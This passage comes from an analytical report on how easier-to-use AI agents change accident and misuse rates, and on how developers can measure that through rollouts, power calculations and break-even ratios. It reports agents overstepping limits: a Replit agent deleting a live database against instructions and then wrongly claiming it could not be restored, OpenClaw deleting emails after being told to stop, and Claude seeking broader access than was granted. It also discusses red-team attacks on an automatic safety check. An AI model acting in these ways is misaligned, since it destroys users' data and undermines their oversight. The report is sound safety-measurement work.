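The simpler form brings in only 12,000 extra people in the first year, but they attract others, so half the market has joined after 7.4 years instead of 9.1. Total time with the product in the first decade rises from 2.0 million to 3.0 million user-years. If the accident rate per user-year stays constant, there are about 53 per cent more accidents in that decade, although the market ends up the same size.

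The real effect could be larger, because an easier product may also attract people who would never have used the harder one. It could be smaller if many of them soon stop using it, which the Bass model leaves out. A company can also skip the slow start by adding AI to an app that people already have. Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Epoch AI thinks this probably explains its reported one billion monthly users.

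### ChatGPT in 2022

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-known case of an AI system becoming much easier to use without becoming much more capable. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike and John Schulman, two of the people behind it, described what had changed. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Schulman said that the models' raw abilities didn't differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

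But the model had also changed. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used example conversations to fine-tune ChatGPT from a model that finished training early that year. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that this data had a big positive impact. Schulman said the model was better at working out what people meant. By the patience test, most of this counts as saved effort, since a patient user of the older models could have reworded a request several times and pasted the earlier exchange into each new one. The models available to developers were improving too, and VentureBeat described a closely related one that came out at around the same time.

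ChatGPT was free, but using OpenAI's models had already been inexpensive. OpenAI charged developers two cents per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for its largest GPT-3.5 model, so a typical question cost about a cent. People could also type requests into a page on its developer site without writing code. ChatGPT therefore removed some fairly small obstacles, such as finding that site, adding a payment card once the free credit ran out, and learning what the settings meant.

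Publicity mattered, but OpenAI had not planned much of it. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. In the Bass model, q represents this effect. Ease of use strengthens it because someone who sees a screenshot can try the same thing a minute later. When asked what was driving the growth, Leike said "we don't understand". Nobody varied the interface, the price and the model separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Judging by the benchmarks, new capability was probably the least important, unless the model's better grasp of what people meant counts as new capability.

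ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and 100 million weekly users by that November, according to Orosz's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI now puts the weekly figure at 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this figure may count people more than once if they have several accounts or devices.

Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that testers had found some unwanted outputs before the launch, but that GPT-3.5 generated all of them too, so releasing ChatGPT as a research preview "felt fine". This was a reasonable judgement about harm per use, but it left out the number of uses, which nobody at OpenAI expected to grow as it did.

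It also left out who the users would be. Schulman's biggest concern had been that the model made things up. In June 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers said he had not realised that it could do this, though most people who had sought out a language model on a developer site would probably have known.

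### More uses, different users, more practice

As a technology spreads, people use it more, the newcomers may be less careful or skilled than the early users, and everyone gets practice. The combined effect can be confusing. Suppose that 10,000 early users each run 10 sessions a month with an agent and have one accident per 1,000 sessions, or 100 accidents a month in total. The agent then becomes easier to use, and 40,000 newcomers join who run just as many sessions each but have three accidents per 1,000. The monthly total rises to 1,300. Of the 1,200 extra accidents, 400 would have happened even at the early users' accident rate, and the other 800 are due to the newcomers' higher rate.

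Now suppose that practice halves everybody's accident rate. The total drops to 650, but that is still six and a half times as many accidents as before the newcomers arrived. The average rate, 1.3 per 1,000 sessions, is also higher than it was then. To show both the learning and the extra accidents, a developer would have to report the improvement of individual users as well as the average.

Each person's exposure also grows over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This wider range of tasks complicates the idea that people learn with practice, because someone with six months' experience may still be a beginner at the task they are attempting.

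The best evidence on the mix of users comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 per cent of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time.

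These figures measure success, and an unsuccessful session usually does no damage. Other findings suggest that novices might have fewer accidents than experts. A typical novice's request led the agent to take about five actions, while an expert's led it to take 12, so experts gave it more chances to do something destructive. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs also reached verified success nearly as often as people in software jobs (29 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent). Rogers described the earliest adopters of new products as venturesome, and if that holds for agents, later users may be more cautious. The assumption that newcomers have three times as many accidents could therefore be too high or too low.

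### A century of road deaths

Cars have a much longer record of use and accidents. The table shows US government figures for three years, spaced about half a century apart.

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 54,589 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 3,247 | 40,901 | 1.3 |

Between 1921 and 1972, US road deaths per mile driven fell by 82 per cent. But Americans drove 23 times as far, so four times as many people died. Between 1972 and 2023, the rate fell by another 71 per cent while the distance driven grew only 2.6-fold, and deaths dropped by a quarter.

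In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed compared 20 countries and found that those with more vehicles per person had fewer road deaths per vehicle but more road deaths per person. By his formula, doubling the number of vehicles in a country of fixed population raises deaths by 26 per cent. Many rich countries later had far fewer deaths than the formula predicts.

Over the century, engineers built divided highways and stronger cars, legislators required seat belts and cracked down on drunk driving, and hospitals got better at saving people with severe injuries. A mile on a motorway is also safer than a mile through a town, so the rate can fall just because more of the driving is on motorways. It would therefore be wrong to credit the falling rate to drivers learning from experience.

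Studies of new drivers isolate the effect of practice better. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) followed newly licensed drivers in Canada and found that their crash rate fell by about 40 per cent within roughly six months. Some of that drop may be due to age, but the drivers were only six months older. If users of agents learn as quickly, their accidents will be concentrated in the first months, and a fast-growing product will always have many users in that period.

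### Spending what was saved

People may respond to a safer product by taking more risks, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975. Engineering studies implied that US highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the safety devices the government required in new cars. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast from earlier trends and concluded that the rules had saved nobody on balance. Some people would have bought the devices anyway, and others drove more dangerously because they felt protected. The data over time showed fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians.

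Later research has mostly found that the offset is incomplete. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied US seat-belt laws from 1983 to 1997. If belts made people drive recklessly, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen when more drivers wore belts. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this and concluded that the laws had saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated.

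A trial in Munich in the 1980s came closer to Peltzman's result. Some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes and the rest didn't, and the two groups had accidents about equally often. Observers who didn't know which taxis had the brakes recorded sharper cornering in the ones that did. Perhaps the results differ because drivers can feel what anti-lock brakes do every time they brake hard and can use them to go faster, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

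An automatic check on an agent is like the brakes in that users notice it all the time, because the agent no longer asks them for approval. They can respond by giving the agent longer jobs and watching it less closely. But unlike the taxi drivers, they can't easily tell how well the check works, so they may adjust their behavior too much or too little.

Rebound is a similar effect, in which people do more of something because it takes less effort or money. When cars use less fuel, each mile costs less and people drive more. Small and Van Dender (2007) estimated that in the US between 1966 and 2001, a 10 per cent cut in the fuel cost per mile led people to drive about 2.2 per cent further in the long run. The effect had roughly halved by the end of the period, perhaps because people had become richer and minded the cost less.

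Rebound could be much larger for agents than for cars, because fuel is only part of the cost of driving, while reading and approving commands can be most of the work of using an agent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that business customers who used Claude Code's auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests than those who didn't. If auto mode caused the whole difference, total accidents would fall only if the accident rate per pull request fell by more than 20 per cent (1 − 1/1.25). But auto mode may not have caused all of it, since these users chose the mode and people with more work have more reason to choose it.

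People can also use the saved effort for riskier work. In the expertise study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, such as deploying new versions, rose from 14 to 21 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. A mistake in a live system can do more damage than one in a draft. The models also improved over those months, so users may have been right to trust them with more, and convenience may not explain the shift.

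### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how people supervise an agent as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user request and the next.)

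Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each of the agent's actions to watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Anthropic doesn't report how many interruptions stopped a dangerous action, so the study can't be used to estimate the "share not caught" in the accident formula.

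The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad accident early on may have stopped using the product before reaching that point. Part of the rise in automatic approval could therefore reflect differences between the people who stayed and those who left, rather than changes in how individual users behaved.

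*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Counting objections made after the agent had finished, they pushed back on half of all prompts, so they were clearly paying attention to the results. A later objection is enough for badly written code, which the agent can rewrite, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of something.

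Some of the growth in autonomy seems to have come without new capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. Most turns were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

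Agents also had less human supervision on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. This figure is closer to a measure of how often an accident would be permanent than to an accident rate, because an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, is usually what the user wanted.

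People can interrupt an agent only if the product allows it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that the browser agents from Perplexity and Browser Use didn't let people take part while a task was running. Even experienced users of such products can't watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving its actions.

### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people make software without programming. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. That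 change protects beginners without requiring more effort or skill from them.

The second case involved an expert, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and continued when Yue told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Weeks of good experience had led her to give the agent a more valuable inbox, where it failed in a way that the small one could not have revealed.

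Both accounts show how an agent can destroy data despite a clear instruction, and Replit's response addressed a specific cause. But neither account helps to estimate how often such accidents happen. A hundred reports of deleted data would mean one reported accident in 10,000 sessions if people had run a million sessions, but one in ten million if they had run a billion. The reports would also cover an unknown fraction of all accidents. Lemkin and Yue posted about theirs to large audiences, while someone who loses a folder of holiday photographs may tell only their family.

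A rise in accident reports doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous per use, either. If reports double while use triples, and people are as likely to report an accident as before, accidents per use have fallen by a third. Outsiders rarely know how much agents are used, and developers don't always have usage data in a form that lets them calculate the rate. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, so it could not calculate accidents per session for agents that other companies build on its models, even if every victim reported their accident.

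## Estimating the effect of a new agent feature

A developer about to release a feature can estimate its effect on harm better than outsiders who count accident reports, because the developer decides who gets the feature and what to record. For example, a hypothetical "overnight mode" lets an agent work through a list of jobs while the user sleeps, without stopping to ask. The agent keeps the user's logins for email, shops, a bank and work systems. An automatic check, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, decides which actions to allow.

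The right comparison for overnight mode is the same model in the same weeks with the mode off, when users log in themselves each time and approve actions as the agent works. Comparing it with last year's product would mix the effect of overnight mode with that of a better model. The outcome to compare is harm per month per person offered the feature. Harm per session would mislead, because one eight-hour night might replace five short daytime sessions.

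The table lists the main routes to harm and the factor in the misuse or accident formula that each one changes.

| Route | Type | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows an ex-partner's password has the agent read their email every night | Misuse | Number of actors |
| A fraudster has the agent try stolen passwords while the fraudster sleeps | Misuse | Attempts per actor |
| A thief breaks into a user's agent account and finds every login in one place | Misuse | Damage per success |
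| People hand over jobs they would not have started themselves | Accident | Sessions |
| The agent can reach the bank, the inbox and the shop in one session | Accident | Dangerous actions per session |
| Nobody is awake to object | Accident | Share not caught |
| A mistake repeats until morning | Accident | Damage per uncaught action |

Harm caused by instructions hidden in a web page for the agent to follow is a borderline case. It counts as an accident because the user doesn't intend it, even though the attacker does.

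Some of the effort that overnight mode saves will make no difference to misuse. Murray and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that looked for bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least a tenth of the resources an attack needs. Overnight mode helps little with a fraud if the bottleneck is turning the proceeds into cash, but much more if it is logging in to hundreds of accounts.

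### Offering the feature to some users first

The most direct design is a randomised rollout, in which the developer offers overnight mode to a random half of users and counts harm in both halves. Many of those offered it will never switch it on, so the effect of being offered the mode can differ from the effect of using it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Access cut the time people spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week, but those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, also separates the effect of access from the effect of use.

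Total harm after a launch depends on the average effect across everyone offered the feature. The effect on actual users matters if the developer expects many more people to switch the feature on later. Comparing users with non-users would give the wrong answer, because people choose for themselves whether to switch on overnight mode, as the early users of auto mode did.

A small trial can also miss effects that depend on other people. In the Copilot trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with access, and there was no significant change in time spent in meetings, which nobody can cut alone. Similarly, a trial that gave overnight mode to one user in a hundred would run too early to detect criminals selling each other ready-made job lists for it.

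If the feature has to be available to everyone, the developer can still randomise who gets an invitation to try it. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) explains the logic of this design, known as random encouragement. The effect of using the feature is

(harm among invited − harm among others) / (share using it among invited − share using it among others).

For example, 30 per cent of invited people might switch on overnight mode, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. If monthly accidents are 14 per 100,000 among the invited and 12 per 100,000 among the rest, the estimate is 2 / 0.20 = 10 extra accidents a month per 100,000 people who use the feature.

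The formula works only if the invitation affects harm solely by getting people to switch the feature on. An invitation that says "let your agent handle it tonight" may also make people less careful with the ordinary agent. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, treats the design as an experiment in which some people don't comply with their assignment. The design measures the effect on people whom an invitation can persuade. A fraudster who goes looking for overnight mode will use it with or without an invitation, so we learn almost nothing about determined misuse from random encouragement. The design also needs far more data, because the difference between the groups is smaller than the effect on users. In the example, it is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many people.

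The developer could instead release the feature to different countries on different dates and compare those that have it with those still waiting. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, 2019) examines how to schedule changes that are hard to withdraw. The share of places with the change should grow steadily if its effects occur only in the period when it happens, but should start smaller and finish larger if the effects last longer.

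Staggered comparisons fail when the places that get the feature early were already following a different trend. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents at different times with similar projects that had not. After adoption, code complexity rose by roughly 39 per cent. But in projects that already used AI in their code editors, complexity was significantly above the comparison group two months before the first agent-written pull request, so the agents can't have caused that part of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues call such signs "concerning", but don't think they are widespread enough to invalidate the results. The developer of overnight mode should check for similar gaps before each release date and choose the order of countries at random.

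Many companies also release features in stages for safety, starting with a few users and monitoring for problems. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes software that monitors results continuously and sets the pace of the rollout. Running an ordinary significance test every day will eventually produce a false alarm, so the framework uses a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. A staged rollout is a good way to catch a bug that annoys one user in fifty, but it will rarely catch a harm that affects one in 100,000 while only a few thousand people have the feature.

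### Tests that don't wait for harm

Before launch, the developer can estimate the share of dangerous actions that get through by planting some as a test. It can set up fake inboxes and bank accounts, slip dangerous commands into an overnight job, and count how many the automatic check blocks. The people who build the check must not see the test cases in advance. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks it had kept back, and the check caught about half of those it had previously missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

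Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real work, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. A test made up of obvious dangers can instead make a check look better than it would be on ambiguous jobs. Tests with planted actions also don't measure how many dangerous actions the agent will propose on its own, or how many people will use it.

The developer can estimate how much effort the feature saves a misuser by measuring how many minutes of attention people spend on a harmless stand-in task. Participants might collect order records from 20 dummy shop accounts, with half the participants using overnight mode and half working without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also running the AI alone, which would show whether the person contributes anything once the job has started.

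Stand-in tasks mislead when they leave out the hard part of the real task. A dummy shop probably won't lock an account after a suspicious login, so the trial may exaggerate how easy the real crime has become. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar tasks are and extending a result to a dangerous task only after the stand-in has explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on other, similar tasks (R² > 0.25). A timed trial, like any uplift experiment, also can't measure how many people would attempt the crime.

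Experts would have to estimate the remaining quantities, which are the number of willing misusers and the share who would otherwise use another tool. The ransomware experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind, so the estimates should be ranges, recorded before the launch. Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical forecast can be shown to be wrong. If experts predict ten times as much damage and none appears, the developer knows that the model needs revising, whereas almost any outcome could be consistent with a forecast of "significantly" more damage.

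### Harm that the trial miscounts

People who want overnight mode badly enough can open new accounts until they get it, which biases a trial that randomises by account. Someone who opens five accounts has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting the feature on at least one. Suppose each half of the trial starts with 100 misusers, and 40 from the half without overnight mode open new accounts and get it. The developer will count 140 misusers with the feature and 60 without, and may conclude that the feature more than doubles misuse, even though the total number of misusers is still 200.

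Counting only accounts that existed before the announcement avoids this error but leaves out the newcomers the feature attracts, who are the people the small-obstacles view is about. The developer can report both counts, link accounts that share a payment card or device, and randomise whole countries when estimating misuse, but none of these methods is fully reliable.

Much of the harm will also occur on other companies' systems. A shop may notice a fraudulent order without knowing that an agent placed it, while the developer has a record of the order but doesn't know it was fraudulent. The developer could count these cases only if the agent identified itself to the sites it visits and the sites reported fraud to the developer. Even then, some of the fraudsters may have switched from a rival's agent, in which case the trial would show an increase in fraud although the number of victims hasn't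 changed.

The feature can also change how much harm the developer detects, because

harm recorded = harm that occurred × share detected.

If overnight mode keeps a full record of every night's work, detection might rise from 20 to 40 per cent. With 200 cases of misuse in each half of the trial, the developer would record 40 without the feature and 80 with it. The feature can also make harm harder to detect. A bank that recognises a saved login may raise no alarm, and a user may not discover for weeks that the agent cancelled an insurance policy. The developer can remedy both problems by keeping the same records for both halves and having reviewers examine sessions from each without knowing which half they came from.

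### Why rare harm takes millions of sessions

Imagine that one session in 100,000 causes a serious accident when overnight mode is off, and the developer wants to know whether the feature doubles that rate. With n sessions in each half of the trial, chance makes the difference between the two measured rates vary with a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average of the two rates, 0.000015. For significance at the 5 per cent level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. A trial has 80 per cent power if it passes that bar four times in five when the effect is real. For that, the true difference d must be another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the standard formula, as Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, set it out:

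n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Here d is 0.00001, so

n ≈ 2 × 0.000015 × 7.85 / 0.00001² ≈ 2,350,000.

The trial needs 2.35 million sessions in each half, and the developer should expect about 24 accidents without the feature and 47 with it. The number of sessions needed to detect a doubling is inversely proportional to the accident rate, so the half without the feature always needs enough sessions to produce about 24 accidents, however rare they are. Detecting a smaller increase requires far more accidents.

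| Accident rate with the feature off | Increase to detect | Power | Sessions in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 80% | 2.35 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 95% | 3.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 80% | 7.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 80% | 43 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 80% | 23.5 million |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent power for safety studies, because overlooking a real danger costs more than a false alarm.

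The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but a careless user is careless in many of them. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, allowing for this raised the number of sessions needed from 1,472 to 2,246. Using the smaller number, with correspondingly fewer users, more than doubled the rate of false alarms, to 11.4 per cent. One real test planned for one week turned out to need four. Their method also assumes that the feature doesn't change how many sessions each person has, but overnight mode is likely to change this. In such cases they suggest counting events per user instead.

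Even if a trial of n sessions has no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n per session, at 95 per cent confidence. Murray and colleagues mention that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show by observation alone that an agent meets that standard, testers would need about three billion hours without a comparably serious failure.

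In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use tests on a few hundred requests to try to forecast how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set. They estimate the probability that the model will respond harmfully to each request, even if it almost never does, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability is divided by a constant each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful response 0.1 per cent of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1 per cent of the time, the constant is 1.5. The forecast is then about 5 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

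In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for up to 90,000 requests came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and were too low 34 per cent of the time. The developer of overnight mode could make similar forecasts by replaying the same jobs many times on copies of real accounts. But the method assumes that the test jobs resemble the real ones, and people may ask an agent that works all night to do jobs that nobody has thought to test.

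### Blocked actions, reversals and near misses

Because accidents are rare, developers may want to count near misses instead. If there are 50 near misses for every accident, near misses occur in one session in 2,000, and detecting a doubling takes only about 47,000 sessions in each half. This works only if the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same, and overnight mode is likely to change it. Suppose users stop 30 of every 100 dangerous actions while awake and none overnight. If the developer counts only stopped actions as near misses, near misses fall from 30 to 0 while accidents rise from 70 to 100.

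Counting blocked actions has a different weakness, because most of them may be false alarms. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and 0.4 per cent of the rest. It will block about 44 actions, of which 40 are harmless. If the number of dangerous actions doubles, the total blocked rises by only 10 per cent, to 49. A worse check can even make the agent look safer, because it blocks fewer actions while letting more harm through.

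Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a blocked action. False alarms alone could explain this figure, which Anthropic calls evidence that the check is "doing real work". If the check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions, a session with 25 actions has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false block.

A developer can learn more from reading the blocked actions than from counting them. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full control of the account. An employee might not have noticed either mistake for a long time. A developer who grades each block by the damage it prevented can compare the serious blocks with overnight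 mode on and off.

Reversals, in which people undo the agent's work, are closer to real damage. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers reversed 6.1 per cent of the accepted pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for those written by people. But people can reverse only what they notice and can still undo. An email sent to a customer can't be undone, so it will never appear in the count, however much harm it does. The count also includes changes that people reversed simply because they disliked them.

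Whether agents appear to increase or reduce harm can depend on what a study measures in place of harm. For example, Kraishan found that agents' code was less likely than people's to contain signs of security weakness, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that automated warnings about code rose by about 18 per cent after projects adopted agents.

A harm rate can also fall just because its denominator grows. According to *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), the density of structural flaws in Java projects fell by 6.7 per cent after they adopted coding agents, but the number of flaws didn't fall. The projects had grown 12.8 per cent more than those in the comparison group, so the same flaws were spread over more code. Overnight mode could similarly lower the rate of harm per session by adding thousands of trivial sessions, without reducing the amount of harm.

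### When accidents rise

Overnight mode replaces the user's approval with an automatic check, so whether accidents rise depends on how much better the check is and how many more dangerous actions the agent takes. If dangerous actions grow by a factor g and each uncaught one does the same damage, accidents rise when

g × (share the check misses) > (share users miss).

The break-even value of g is therefore the share users miss divided by the share the check misses. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, people missed 86.4 per cent of dangerous actions and the check missed 11 per cent. At those rates, dangerous actions could grow 0.864 / 0.11 ≈ 7.8-fold before accidents increased. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

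| Users catch | Check catches | Break-even growth in dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 89% | 7.8-fold |
| 50% | 89% | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 83% | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 83% | 0.6-fold |

If users catch 90 per cent of dangerous actions and the check that replaces them misses 17 per cent, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases, accidents rise immediately. The number of dangerous actions would have to fall by 41 per cent to keep accidents level.

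Even a 7.8-fold margin may not be enough for overnight mode. If people run twice as many sessions and each contains four times as many dangerous actions, because the agent works for hours and can reach more accounts, dangerous actions grow eightfold. A mistake such as a wrong rule for sorting email may also do three times as much damage if it runs until morning, which would cut the break-even from 7.8 to 2.6.

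The margin also depends on what the product does with overnight mode off. If the same automatic check already approves actions during the day, as it now does by default in Claude Code, overnight mode is no better at catching mistakes. The break-even is then 1, so any increase in dangerous actions means more accidents. A developer can count the better check as a benefit of overnight mode only if its users still approve each action.

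### A range for misuse

Three numbers are needed to estimate the rise in misuse: how far effort falls, how strongly attempts respond (the elasticity, ε), and how much of the rise comes from people who would have used another tool (the displacement share, δ). With constant elasticity,

net extra attempts = attempts before × [(new effort / old effort)^ε − 1] × (1 − δ).

In this hypothetical example, there are 1,000 harmful attempts a month with overnight mode off, and the feature cuts the attention a job needs from 60 minutes to 30 in a timed trial. The table gives the extra attempts for a range of plausible values.

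| | ε = −0.1 | ε = −0.5 | ε = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | 57 | 331 | 2,400 |
| δ = 0.5 | 36 | 207 | 1,500 |
| δ = 0.9 | 7 | 41 | 300 |

The estimate ranges from 7 to 2,400 extra attempts, so a developer who publishes only the middle figure of 207 would hide most of the uncertainty. Starting from that middle figure, varying ε over its range changes the estimate 42-fold, and varying δ changes it eightfold. If the timed trial were so imprecise that the true fall in effort could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the estimate would change only about fourfold. The estimate is most sensitive to elasticity, which nobody has measured for most kinds of misuse.

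For professional criminals the order may be different. Their displacement share, δ, is probably close to 1, where small errors have large effects. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the net increase tenfold. Assuming a constant elasticity is also a simplification. For people with an elasticity of −2, halving the effort multiplies attempts by 4 under that assumption but by 2.7 in the threshold model.

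Before launching the feature, the developer could learn more about elasticity by running an experiment on the existing agent. It could require some randomly chosen users to log in again every hour and others once a day, then have reviewers compare how many in each group attempt something harmful. The groups would have to be enormous if misuse is rare, but the result would replace a guess about the most important input. The developer must also weight attempts by the damage they do. One thief who steals a store of saved logins may do more harm than hundreds of people who snoop on an ex-partner's email, so the developer should estimate each route in the first table separately.

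### What legitimate users would lose

Withholding the feature also has a cost. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the problem the Misuse–Use Tradeoff, because nearly every measure that prevents misuse also hinders some legitimate use. They propose multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = harm from misuse / value of legitimate use

targetedness ratio = percentage cut in that harm / percentage cut in that value.

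Anderljung and Hazell's wording inverts the percentages in the targetedness ratio, but their equation and argument require the harm percentage in the numerator. If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. The same arithmetic works if the harm includes accidents, which they leave out of their definition of misuse.

For example, overnight mode might be worth $10 million a month to its users and do $500,000 of harm a month, a value ratio of 0.05. Cancelling it removes all of the harm and all of the value, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.05. On these numbers, cancelling would be a mistake. Suppose instead that holding payments to new recipients until morning prevents 60 per cent of the harm and removes 2 per cent of the value. The targetedness ratio is then 30 and the product is 1.5, because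 the delay prevents $300,000 of harm and loses $200,000 of value.

The benefit is easy to overestimate. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 software developers, found that coding tools up to and including autonomous agents cumulatively increased how often people saved changes to code by 180 per cent, but increased the number of projects by only 50 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found large gains in output only in projects that had not used AI tools before. Removing prompts doesn't necessarily save time either. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules got 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including time spent on the rules, was not reliably lower. For overnight mode, an estimate of the benefit has to subtract the time people spend checking the work the next morning.

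Some restrictions also help legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, and far fewer people would then use email. Similarly, people may give an agent more of their logins if it cannot empty their bank account.

### Keeping friction where it matters

These ratios support adding friction to steps that are rare in ordinary use, common in harmful use and hard to undo. If overnight mode takes 500 actions a night and 0.8 per cent of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API data, the agent could finish 496 and leave four for the user to approve in the morning. Actions that might need approval include payments to new recipients, permanent deletions and messages to strangers. The list has to be short, or people may approve it as automatically as they approve other permission prompts.

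Software can also make some of these steps reversible. Keeping deleted files for 30 days doesn't burden the user, and it means the agent doesn't need to ask before deleting them. Reading private information is harder to deal with because it looks harmless at the time, but nobody can take the information back once the agent has passed it on. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about being able to undo an action and to work out afterwards what had happened. A readable record would help users of overnight mode find mistakes while there is still time to fix them.

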